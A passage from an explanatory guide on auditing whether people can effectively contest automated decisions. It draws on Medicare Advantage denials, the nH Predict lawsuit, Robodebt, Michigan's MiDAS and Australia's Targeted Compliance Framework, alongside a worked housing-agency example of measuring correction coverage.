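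Reviewers who reverse 997 of every 1,000 denials are probably not weighing each one. They may have a policy of approving every appeal, nearly every appeal may come with a document that settles the matter, or the denials may be so poor that anyone who looks at them again reverses them. Insurers reverse some other denials much less often. Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations denying long-term rehab care at high rates* cites a companion report, which found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals (272 of 754) and 43% of those for inpatient rehabilitation (1,406 of 3,295).

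The Inspector General concludes from the 95% figure that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and that the unappealed denials, which made up 82% of the total, are a cause for concern. To find out how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, physicians would have to review a random sample of them, as they did for the same office's 2022 report on denied care.

Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which advocates for Medicare Advantage, replied that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped over 15% of their authorisation requirements in the programme. That should mean fewer denials, but it doesn't show whether the remaining denials are right.

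The report also singles out naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of all the nursing requests, including some for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, but the rate for other denials was probably almost as high. With half the requests and a 14% denial rate, naviHealth issued about 58% of the denials. If people appealed all denials equally often, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the other appealed denials to reach 95% overall. Whatever makes these appeals so successful seems to affect the whole industry.

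### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

naviHealth is also at the centre of the best-known lawsuit about AI and denied care. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by patients and their families, alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement. It also alleges that staff had to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who didn't.

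The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the claim was circulating again in September 2026 as if it were breaking news. The complaint bases the figure on an allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. Even if that allegation is true, the figure is an overturn rate for appealed denials, which reveals little about the patients who didn't appeal.

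The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at roughly 0.2%, but it cites a study of a different market, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate was 11.5% in 2024, and 18% for the nursing admissions that the Inspector General examined. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the error rate, the 1% target and the disciplinary action. It adds that the reversal figure appears to describe the whole market rather than UnitedHealth's plans.

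Measuring nH Predict's actual error rate would require defining an error, since the tool predicts an amount of care and can be wrong by one day or by thirty. An auditor could ask physicians to decide how long each patient in a random sample needed to stay, without showing them the prediction. The auditor could then compare their answers with the predictions to test the tool, and with the dates on which the insurer stopped paying to test its decisions.

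The lawsuit may never produce such a figure. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), both concern whether UnitedHealth honored its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients could therefore win by showing that a machine made the decisions, even if many of the denials were medically right.

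The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over much of what an auditor would ask for. It covers documents on how the company designed and used nH Predict, how it assessed and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and the underlying data. The company disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has deferred that question.

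On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). The patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance, and the new defence responds with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that have gone through a regulator. Under the previous timetable, the patients had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may have moved, because the court also told both sides to propose new ones. The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong.

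### Whether the reviewer is independent

Reviewers may not want to embarrass a colleague by overturning the colleague's decision. The auditor can check the names in the log to see whether anyone reviewed their own decision, then find out who manages the reviewers and whether their budget pays for successful appeals. If the agency assigns appeals at random, the auditor can also compare overturn rates between reviewers who share a manager with the original officer and those who don't.

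Outside review can also influence an organisation's own reviewers. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The Inspector General has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. In KFF's figures for 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (public cover for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federally run Affordable Care Act market, neither of which has automatic outside review. This is consistent with the Inspector General's suggestion, but the programmes also differ in their members and the care those members request, so outside review is only one possible reason for the gap.

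The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take disputes to an independent body. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and reversed the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with insurance, the figure covers only decisions that people cared enough to dispute, so it doesn't mean that half of all the platforms' decisions are wrong.

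One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reversed more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first transparency report. That figure includes default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't supply the content in dispute. The platform may still have been right to remove the post in those cases, so the overturn rate among cases in which somebody looked at the content is a better basis for comparing dispute bodies. Platforms also don't have to obey the rulings, so a reversal may change nothing for the user.

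### What the reviewer sees, and what they can change

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation and the officer's refusal may start by looking for reasons to agree with them. Hiding everything would make the review worse, though, because the tenant's appeal is about the data the AI used. The agency could show reviewers the data and the tenant's new evidence, and reveal the recommendation only after they have entered a provisional decision.

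The auditor can test whether seeing the recommendation and the original result influences reviewers by having the agency hide both in a random half of its appeals for a year. The two halves should contain about the same share of people who qualify, so a clear difference in overturn rates would mean that seeing them does influence reviewers. With 245 appeals in each half, the agency would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points. The panel would then have to re-decide some appeals from each half to establish in which half reviewers were right more often.

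Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. An appeals team may be able to confirm a refusal on its own but need a manager's signature to reverse one. The auditor should look for appeals that the reviewer first decided to allow but that were finally refused, and ask who changed the result. Draft decisions and emails are the best places to look, because the final record may contain only the manager's answer.

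The time a reviewer spent on a file shows whether they could have read it, and how long the person waited determines whether winning still helps. A tenant who wins her appeal three months after being evicted gains little from it. Averages can hide such delays. KFF found that large insurers typically answered ordinary requests for care in about a day, but that figure is a median, so it doesn't show how long the slowest requests took, and insurers don't have to publish how many missed the legal limit. The agency's auditor should ask for the slowest 5% of appeals and find out what happened to those applicants while they waited.

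### AI on both sides of an appeal

An organisation can also use AI to decide appeals. If it runs the same model on the same data, it will get the same answer without reviewing the decision. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide users' complaints by automated means alone, but a person who signs whatever the AI recommends would meet the wording of that rule but not its purpose. The auditor can measure how much these reviewers rely on the AI by placing wrong recommendations in invented appeals, as in the test for the officers.

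An AI that only summarises appeals for a human reviewer can still cause wrong decisions. If a tenant's payslip is the ninth attachment and the summary leaves it out, even a careful reviewer may get the decision wrong. To test this, the auditor can submit invented appeals in which one document proves the case, and vary where it appears and whether it is a typed letter or a crooked photograph. The results should show whether the summary mentioned the document, whether the reviewer opened it, and whether reviewers allow the appeal when the summary leaves it out.

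People also use AI to write their appeals. This could help those who struggle with official letters, but it can also change the overturn rate even if the refusals stay the same. If a chatbot makes appealing easy, more people with weak cases will try, and the rate may fall. If appeals double, reviewers will also have less time for each one. A chatbot may also invent a rule or a date, and a reviewer who notices might distrust a genuine payslip attached to the same letter.

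The auditor can test whether the quality of the writing affects the result by preparing two versions of the same invented appeal, a short note with spelling mistakes and a polished legal argument. Both contain the same facts and documents, and each goes to a different reviewer, chosen at random. If the polished version wins more often across, say, 60 pairs, reviewers are rewarding good writing, and people who write badly and have no help are losing appeals they should win.

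### Deciding the lost appeals again

The 196 people who lost their appeals are the most likely to be missing from any account of the agency's mistakes, because most of them probably gave up after losing. The panel has now re-decided 50 of their cases and found that 10 of these people should have won. In six of the ten cases, the reviewer's reasons do not mention a document the person had sent. In the other four, the reviewer had copied the officer's explanation almost word for word.

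At that rate, about 39 of the 196 lost appeals were wrongly decided. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 50 runs from 11% to 33%, or 22 to 65 appeals.

To pass, reviewers had to reach the same result as the panel in at least 90% of appeals. If all 294 winners deserved to win and 39 of the losers did too, the reviewers were right in 451 of 490 cases, or 92%. That is a pass, but an uncertain one, because the interval for the lost appeals would put the figure anywhere from 87% to 96%. On the same assumptions, about 333 people with good cases appealed and about 12% of them lost, a higher error rate than the 8% across all appeals.

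### How many wrong decisions the agency puts right

Correction coverage is the share of all wrong decisions that the organisation in fact puts right. It avoids the main weakness of the overturn rate because it also counts the wrong refusals that nobody appealed. Before the panel looked at the lost appeals, the agency had an estimated 1,225 wrong refusals, made up of the 294 it reversed and about 931 that nobody appealed:

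correction coverage = 294 ÷ 1,225 = 24%

The 931 is an estimate with an interval of 690 to 1,240, so the interval for coverage is about 19% to 30%. The 150 wrong recommendations that officers overrode don't count here, because they didn't lead to wrong decisions.

Adding the 39 wrongly rejected appeals raises the number of wrong refusals to about 1,264 and lowers coverage to 23%. Both coverage figures assume that the agency has paid all 294 winners and corrected their records. Any winner still waiting for the money must be subtracted from the numerator.

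Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that people appeal, but they reversed only about a fifth of the wrong refusals in the Inspector General's 2022 report within three months. A high overturn rate can coexist with low correction coverage because the overturn rate excludes people who never appealed.

The agency can also use coverage to see where improvement would help most. If its reviewers had decided all 490 appeals correctly, coverage would have risen only from 23% to 26%. If half of the 931 people who did not appeal had done so, and reviewers had been no more accurate than they are now, about 410 of them would have won and coverage would have risen to 56%.

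## Testing whether corrections are carried out and errors stop recurring

The estimate that the housing agency corrects 23% of its wrong refusals assumes that everyone who won an appeal was paid and had their record corrected. To check this, the auditor traces a random sample of 100 of the 294 people who won. The agency has paid 88 of them, after a median wait of 41 days. A register that the agency shares with the local council and several housing charities still lists 30 of the 100 as refused.

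Each of the three levels of correction (the person's own case, other records, and other people affected by the same fault) needs its own test, because an agency may promptly pay everyone who wins a challenge but never look for others who were affected.

### Whether people got what they won

The auditor starts from the appeal decision, finds the payment in the finance system, and asks the tenant whether it arrived. The appeals team's own system is unreliable for this check because it marks a case as closed when the letter goes out, including the cases of the 12 tenants who won their appeals but were not paid. For a suspended account or a refused operation, the auditor checks whether the person can log in again or has had the operation.

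The auditor also recalculates the amount owed. If the agency refused the tenant in May and she won in September, it owes her support from May. Payments that start in September would look like a correction in most reports, even though they leave out the earlier months.

The 41-day median covers only the 88 people who have been paid. It excludes the 12 who are still waiting, so an agency could improve its median by never paying its slowest cases. If the sample is typical, about 35 of the 294 winners are unpaid (Wilson interval 21 to 58).

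In 2025, Australia's Ombudsman tested whether a correction to automated welfare decisions had been carried out. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), people on unemployment benefits can lose money if they miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The framework runs on a large IT system that applies programmed rules, with no sign of machine learning. In April 2022, the law changed so that officials "may", rather than "must", cancel a payment after repeated failures, which meant someone had to consider the person's circumstances first. The system kept cancelling payments automatically, and by July 2024 it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

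According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 604 of the 964 people had received money by 1 December 2025, an average of about A$1,445. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had recommended compensation for another 47 who were still waiting.

The Ombudsman nevertheless found the remedy unfair, for reasons that a count of repayments would not show. DEWR didn't tell people in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payment, and its final letter left out how much they would get. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, with evidence that might be three years old.

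DEWR had also decided to pay only people who would have kept their benefits if an official had considered their circumstances. It argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss. The Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were unlawful either way, and that people had lost money they needed to live on. People can reasonably disagree about whether someone deserves a remedy when a lawful process would have reached the same result, so an auditor should settle this with the organisation before counting corrections. This question matters less at the housing agency, where the panel has already established that the winners in its sample qualified.

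### Records that still show the old result

To find the other records, the auditor lists everywhere the refusal was sent, using data-sharing agreements, export logs and letters to other bodies. The auditor then asks each recipient what its records now show for the 100 winners. Checking that the agency sent an update is only a procedural test, because the recipient may have rejected the file or matched it to the wrong person.

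The 30 people whom the register still shows as refused may lose out again when they apply to the council for a flat or to a charity for a deposit. They probably won't know why. In the EU and UK, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person the data describes can also ask who received it.

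Some recipients will have acted on the wrong result, and correcting their records doesn't undo what they did. If a charity took the tenant off its waiting list, somebody has to put her back in her old place. The auditor should also check the agency's own copies, since an old refusal could be an input to a later recommendation. The auditor should repeat the search a month later in case an overnight import has restored the old entry.

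Seven people are both unpaid and wrongly listed, so 65 of the 100 winners have been paid and have a correct record. Counting only these 65 as corrected lowers the agency's correction coverage from 23% to about 15%.

### Grouping successful appeals by cause

Organisations often record what persuaded the reviewer instead of what went wrong. In the TCF, private employment service providers report missed tasks, and a government agency checks the most serious reports. From April 2022 to July 2024, the agency rejected 27% of the 18,170 reports it investigated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists the reasons, including medical conditions (21%) and confusion about the requirement (21%). One category (8%) combines reports that the provider got wrong, which DEWR could address by training the provider, with unforeseeable transport problems, which it can do little about.

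The investigation couldn't establish how DEWR used the rates at which officials overturned these decisions. Even the existing categories might have been useful. For example, if a fifth of the rejected reports involve people who were confused about what they had to do, it would make sense to test whether the letters explain the requirements clearly.

A better way to group cases is by the earliest step at which the decision went wrong. The auditor does this for all 294 of the housing agency's reversals and traces half of them, 147, to the same field in the wage record. The record gives the amount and date of each person's last payment from an employer. The AI reads the amount as current monthly income and ignores the date, so the tenant's old job still counts as income months after she left it in March.

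The auditor had suspected that wage data arrived late for everybody. Changing or checking one thing at a time helps to locate a cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare the record with payslips | The amounts and dates are correct |
| Model or software | Rerun the cases with only the old wage removed | All 147 recommendations change to approval |
| Rule | Apply the written rule by hand | The rule counts current income only, so it isn't to blame |
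| Staff practice | Watch officers decide similar files | The summary screen omits the date, and few officers open the full record |

The software caused these errors and the screen made them easier for officers to miss, so the agency should repair both. Fixing only the software would leave officers just as likely to miss the next fault of this kind.

The analysis should include appeals that the agency settled or people withdrew. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies and found that they generally didn't look for lessons in cases that ended before a hearing. When people asked the tribunal for a second review of a decision by the benefits service Centrelink, up to 81% of cases ended in a settlement. An agency that studied only the tribunal's written decisions could miss four-fifths of the disputes at that stage, perhaps including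 those in which its position was weakest.

### Searching for other people with the same error

A look-back search checks past decisions for the pattern of a known fault. Here the pattern is a refusal in which the AI counted a wage last paid more than two months earlier. It matches 410 refusals that nobody appealed, and the agency has reopened none of them.

The auditor also has to test the search. The search should find all 147 successful appeals with this cause, and if it misses some, the pattern is too narrow. The auditor can also check the search against the panel's random sample of 400 unappealed refusals, about 18 of which should have the fault if the search is right.

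Some of the 410 refusals may still be correct, for example because the person had found a new job or was above the limit anyway, so the agency has to decide each case again with the right income. If all 410 people qualify, and the agency pays them and corrects their records, coverage would rise from 15% to about 48% without anyone having to appeal.

The search should cover lost appeals and approved applications as well as unappealed refusals. The fault may explain some of the 196 lost appeals, and if support depends on income, some approved applicants may have received too little. The search should go back to the day the agency first used this version of the software. The standard that the auditor set at the start gave the agency three months to fix any cause behind ten or more successful appeals and to search for other people it affected. This fault was behind 147 successful appeals, so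 the agency fails the standard.

A search that is too narrow can miss most of the people affected. DEWR's first remedy covered the 964 people whose payments it had cancelled under one section of the law. The Ombudsman was aware of concerns about another section and cited a Guardian analysis that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000.

DEWR has since widened its search, and its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes two more groups who may be eligible. The first group lost their payments for refusing or leaving a job, in decisions from April 2022 to December 2025 that may not have taken proper account of their circumstances. People in the second group failed to get back in touch with their provider within four weeks, but an IT fault generally cancelled their payments too early,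 in cases going back to December 2020.

DEWR is using its own data to find people who are likely to be eligible, and began inviting them to claim in October 2026. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, the invitations should tell people what was cancelled and when, and let them claim for all their losses at once. If DEWR isn't sure whether someone is eligible, it should invite them anyway. These changes address several of the Ombudsman's criticisms.

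However, people still have to reply to an email about something that may have happened more than five years ago. An auditor should count how many of those invited receive money, and contact some of those who never replied. The housing agency could avoid much of this problem because it has the data to work out how much support the 410 people missed. It could pay those who qualify without asking them to apply, and invite claims only for further losses, such as eviction costs.

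### Robodebt

An agency can lose hundreds of appeals over the same fault without correcting it, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that the scheme took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly across the fortnights of their employment. If the result didn't match the fortnightly income the person had reported, they had to explain the difference.

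Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from January to June, then lost the job and claimed benefits from July to December. If the employer reported the money as income for the whole year, averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, despite having correctly reported no income after June.

Robodebt used arithmetic rather than machine learning. Before Robodebt, the government also compared tax and benefit records, but compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest differences and often asked the employer for more information. Robodebt removed that step. If someone didn't reply, or replied unconvincingly, the system treated them as owing a debt and added a 10% fee. It took money from their current benefits, and the government often seized tax refunds or sent debt collectors. Cancelling one of these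 debts properly would therefore mean correcting records at the tax office and the collection agency too.

In-house lawyers warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The government still started a pilot in 2015 and launched the online version in September 2016. People could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and many won. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of income or debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances.

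One of the most important decisions came in March 2017, when tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address particular questions of law. (Two departments ran the scheme, but Kyrou treats them as one.) It didn't attend, and its written submissions didn't address two of the questions. Its lawyers then concluded that it had no grounds for an appeal, yet in later cases the department didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's decision.

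The department never appealed any of the adverse first-level decisions. It justified continuing with the method by saying that some tribunal members accepted it. That would have been a good reason to ask a court for a definitive answer, but an appeal risked publicity, because the tribunal usually published second-level decisions on benefits and didn't publish first-level ones. In May 2018, someone advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

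The information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the scheme, either. The head of the department was not told about the adverse decisions. The manager of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into Robodebt, that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is fewer than three decisions a month for each member of the branch. If someone had grouped the decisions by reason, nobody would have needed to read them all.

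The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In November of that year, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). This was more than two and a half years after Carney's decision. The scheme ended in June 2020, by which time it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the 2020 settlement with them was worth A$1.2 billion.

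In 2017, an auditor could have exposed the problem by taking a few tribunal decisions that rejected averaging and counting how many new debts the department later raised by the same method. The auditor could also have asked who had read the decisions and what they did next. The Federal Court later said, in a judgment that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

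Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. The tribunal can also make an agency attend a hearing and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions most other members must take into account. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle.

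Some of the old attitude remains. In August 2024, the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating benefit debts. That October, the Department of Social Services said it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. A department may disagree with a tribunal, but an auditor would want to know whether it had asked a court to resolve the disagreement and what it told people whose debts depended on the answer.

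### Ten years to a settlement in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used the MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. MiDAS is generally described as rule-based automation rather than machine learning. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later admitted that no human had checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically imposed large fines. Michigan Public (2022) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives an error rate of 93%.

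The state repaid the money it had taken, but people had also lost homes or gone bankrupt. They sued for damages in 2015, and the state fought the case up to its Supreme Court, where it lost in the summer of 2022. That October it agreed to pay US$20 million. Divided equally among all 40,000 people, that would be US$500 each before legal fees.

A judge gave final approval fifteen months later, over ten years after the first accusations. In August 2024, the University of Michigan's Ford School wrote that people had waited nearly nine years for the settlement. Michigan would have looked much faster if an auditor had measured only the time to the refund. Auditors should measure the time until the person has received everything the organisation owes, and report refunds and compensation for other losses separately.

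### Confirming that a repair works

Once the housing agency has repaired its software, the auditor reruns the 147 successful appeals and the 410 unappealed refusals to see whether the recommendations change where they should. The auditor also reruns several hundred randomly chosen decisions that the fault did not affect. These should stay the same, and any that change need an explanation.

The unaffected cases matter because repairs can cause new errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR found one fault in the TCF's software in April 2020 and a second in June 2021. Both kept people in the framework's penalty phase for too long, affecting 1,165 people in total. DEWR released repairs for both in August and September 2023. In February 2024, it discovered that those repairs had caused a third fault, which led to 99 incorrect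 penalties for 73 people.

A rerun also can't detect a mistake in the rule the auditor tests against. DEWR's software tests checked whether the system followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not be assured that the tests also checked it against the law. The unlawful cancellations began in April 2022 but went undetected until September 2023, when outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The housing agency's auditor should therefore get the expected answers from the panel, not from the team that wrote the repair.

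After the repair, the auditor checks whether the fault recurs. It affected at least 557 of the agency's 9,800 refusals, or 5.7%. A random sample of 59 new refusals would probably reveal the fault if the repair had done nothing. But if the repair had removed only four-fifths of the errors, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about half the time. Since a computer can recognise this fault, it is better to run the search on every new refusal each month. For faults that only a human can recognise, the auditor will need a larger sample.

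If the organisation pauses a faulty process during the repair, someone should check that the pause is complete. DEWR paused cancellations under one section of the law in July 2024 but did not pause those under another section until September. In the meantime, the system automatically cancelled the payments of a further 45 people under that second section. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan made restarting the first two elements in October 2026 conditional on assurance work and system tests. DEWR restarted them on 26 October and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. Checks for recurring errors are most useful in the months after such a restart, when few people have had time to appeal.

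### Why retraining on appeals can mislead

People who appeal are not typical of people who receive a refusal. This creates a difficulty if the agency feeds the results of appeals back into the AI so that it learns from its mistakes, as its developers may suggest.

If the developers use only the 490 appeals, 60% of the refusals in their data are marked as wrong. The true share among all refusals is about 13%, so the new model would probably approve far too many people. If they use all 9,800 refusals and treat those that nobody appealed as correct, they understate the share of wrong refusals. Of the 557 refusals known to contain the misread wage, they would mark 147 as wrong and 410 as right. The model would learn that refusing people like the tenant is correct in about three-quarters of cases.

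Retraining can also favour people who find it easier to appeal. If people fluent in the language the decision letter is written in appeal six times as often as everyone else, most of the corrected examples will come from them. The model may then learn to approve applicants who resemble them and keep refusing others with equally good cases. Some appeals also succeed because of a document that isn't in the model's data, so retraining on those cases may teach it a false pattern in the data it does have.

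The panel's decisions on randomly chosen refusals are much better training data, if the developers weight them properly. Each of the 400 unappealed refusals in the sample stands for about 23 others. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it is large enough to check whether a retrained one has improved, as long as the developers keep its cases out of the training data. Fixing the misread wage doesn't require retraining, because a programmer can make the software check the date of the last payment.

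## Weighing the evidence and reporting a verdict

The housing agency's auditor now has results that seem to contradict each other. Every sampled letter explained how to appeal, but 55% of the people who didn't appeal didn't know they could. Reviewers decided 92% of appeals correctly, but the agency has fully corrected only about 15% of its wrong refusals. The auditor has to turn these results into a verdict the agency's board can act on.

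### Which evidence counts for more

*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, the tests are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

A similar order, from weakest to strongest, suits an audit of contestability:

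1. **Policies and interviews** show what the agency intends and what staff say they do.
2. **Records**, such as logs and letters, show what happened, as far as anyone recorded it.
3. **Tests of behaviour**, such as seeded errors and test calls, show what staff do when the auditor already knows the right answer.
4. **Outcomes**, such as fresh decisions on real cases and payments traced to the tenant, show whether people got what they should have.

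This ranking is for deciding whether a safeguard works. Interviews are still the best evidence of why officers accept wrong refusals, and only the people who didn't appeal can explain why they didn't.

When two results seem to conflict, the auditor should first check whether they measure the same thing. The letters and the survey don't. Every letter includes the paragraph about appeals, and the survey shows that most people missed it. But if officers say they check the wage data and the logs show that few open the full record, the auditor should rely on the logs. The two catch rates, 11% in live work and 15% in the seeded-error test, are close, and because the two methods have different weaknesses, each result makes the other more believable.

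Failure is also easier to establish than success, as PCAOB notes. Eighteen failures in 30 test calls are enough to show that the agency's phone line is unreliable. If all 30 calls had succeeded, the auditor could only have said that the failure rate was probably below 10%.

### Why a strong stage can't make up for a broken one

Of the roughly 1,264 people the agency wrongly refused, 26% appealed. Of those, 88% won, and 65% of the winners have been paid and have a correct record. The average of these three rates is 60%, which sounds like an agency that repairs most of its mistakes. But a person has to get through all three stages, so the rates multiply:

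0.26 × 0.88 × 0.65 = 0.15

One safeguard can make up for another's weakness if it catches the same errors. Financial auditors call this a compensating control, and the PCAOB accepts one only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters. The agency's appeals correct only 15% of wrong refusals, so they don't compensate for officers who catch so few.

Under the PCAOB's rules, therefore, a company's financial controls can't be called effective if they have even one material weakness (a serious gap), however strong the rest are. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes something similar for AI, which is to first exclude any use that fails minimum conditions on people's rights, then compare the remaining options on their merits. The proposal is conceptual and hasn't been trialed, but the order makes sense here.

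The drawback is that an organisation with one broken stage gets the same overall verdict as an organisation with five. The auditor can report a result for each stage next to the overall verdict, so that the board can see what to repair first.

### The Contestability Assessment Score

A popular alternative is to add everything up. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer a Contestability Assessment Score (CAS) from 0 to 1, based on a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own system. It covers eight properties. For each property p, s is the points awarded, m is the maximum, and λ is a weight:

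CAS = the sum of λₚ × sₚ ÷ mₚ over all eight properties

The table gives the weights and the paper's ratings for a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. The last column gives the ratings that the housing agency's manager might plausibly enter.

| Property | What earns full marks | Weight | Radiology system | Housing agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A model that is understandable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
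| Openness to contestation | End users can contest decisions | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Traceability | Detailed, accessible logs, kept for long enough | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguard at all | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | Regular updates in response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | An independent external audit | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
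| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as free appeals and support in several languages | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Explanation quality | Users strongly agree with ten favourable statements | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.551** | **0.734** |

The radiology system gets more than half the available marks although patients have no formal way to appeal. Moreira and colleagues call its safeguards "minimal" but give them full marks, because the scale only distinguishes between none and some. They also rate a bank's credit scoring at 0.44 and a news recommender at 0.32, but the components they list add up to 0.513 and 0.376.

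The weights produce some odd priorities. For the hospital, the paper recommends a formal appeal process, information for patients about their rights, and several other changes that it considers highly feasible. Together they raise the score from 0.551 to 0.622, and only 0.021 of the increase comes from making it easier to contest a diagnosis. Switching to a model that is understandable by design would add 0.15 on its own. Freiesleben and colleagues found that common methods of explaining a model are of limited use for contesting a decision, which is a reason to doubt that explainability deserves the largest weight. A model that people can read directly may help more than those methods do, but the tenant mainly needs to see that her file still contains an old job.

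Because the score is a weighted sum, high marks on some criteria can make up for zeros on others. A system that let nobody contest any decision would lose 0.12 for openness and 0.07 for ease, but could still score 0.81.

The agency scores 0.734 because any refused applicant may appeal, an officer signs every refusal, and the logs are good. It also gets full marks for auditing because an outside auditor is examining it, whatever the auditor finds. If it replaced its AI with a readable formula that misread wages in the same way, its score would rise to 0.884, but it would correct no more refusals than before. The eight properties don't include how many wrong decisions an organisation makes or corrects.

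The questionnaire is still useful as a quick procedural test, since a low mark points to a missing feature. But two people may well fill it in differently, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on subjective assessments. Their credit example gets one point for openness because only applicants can appeal, although the questionnaire awards two if end users can contest decisions.

### A short set of outcome measures

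Five numbers tell the agency's board more than the 0.734 does.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's wrong refusals that officers reverse | 11% | 9% to 13% | At least 80% | Fail |
| People with good cases whom the appeal route puts off | 61% | 55% to 66% | At most 10% | Fail |
| Appeals that reviewers decide correctly | 92% | 87% to 96% | At least 90% | Unresolved |
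| Appeal winners who have been paid and have a correct record | 65% | 55% to 74% | None agreed | None |
| Wrong refusals fully corrected (correction coverage) | 15% | 11% to 19% | None agreed | None |

The intervals cover only sampling error.

The last two rows have no verdict because nobody agreed on a pass mark for them before the audit. The auditor can report both figures and agree on pass marks for the next audit.

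### Who sets the pass marks

An organisation largely sets the criteria that its internal auditors use. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require auditors to use the criteria that the board and senior management have established, if these are adequate. If they aren't, the auditors must find better ones in discussion with the board or senior management. The standards give no numerical criteria.

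This leaves out the tenants, who have the most to lose from a lenient mark. The IIA says public-sector auditors may consider input from people who use government services. The agency's auditor could ask a tenants' organisation to comment on the proposed marks before the audit, and publish any disagreement.

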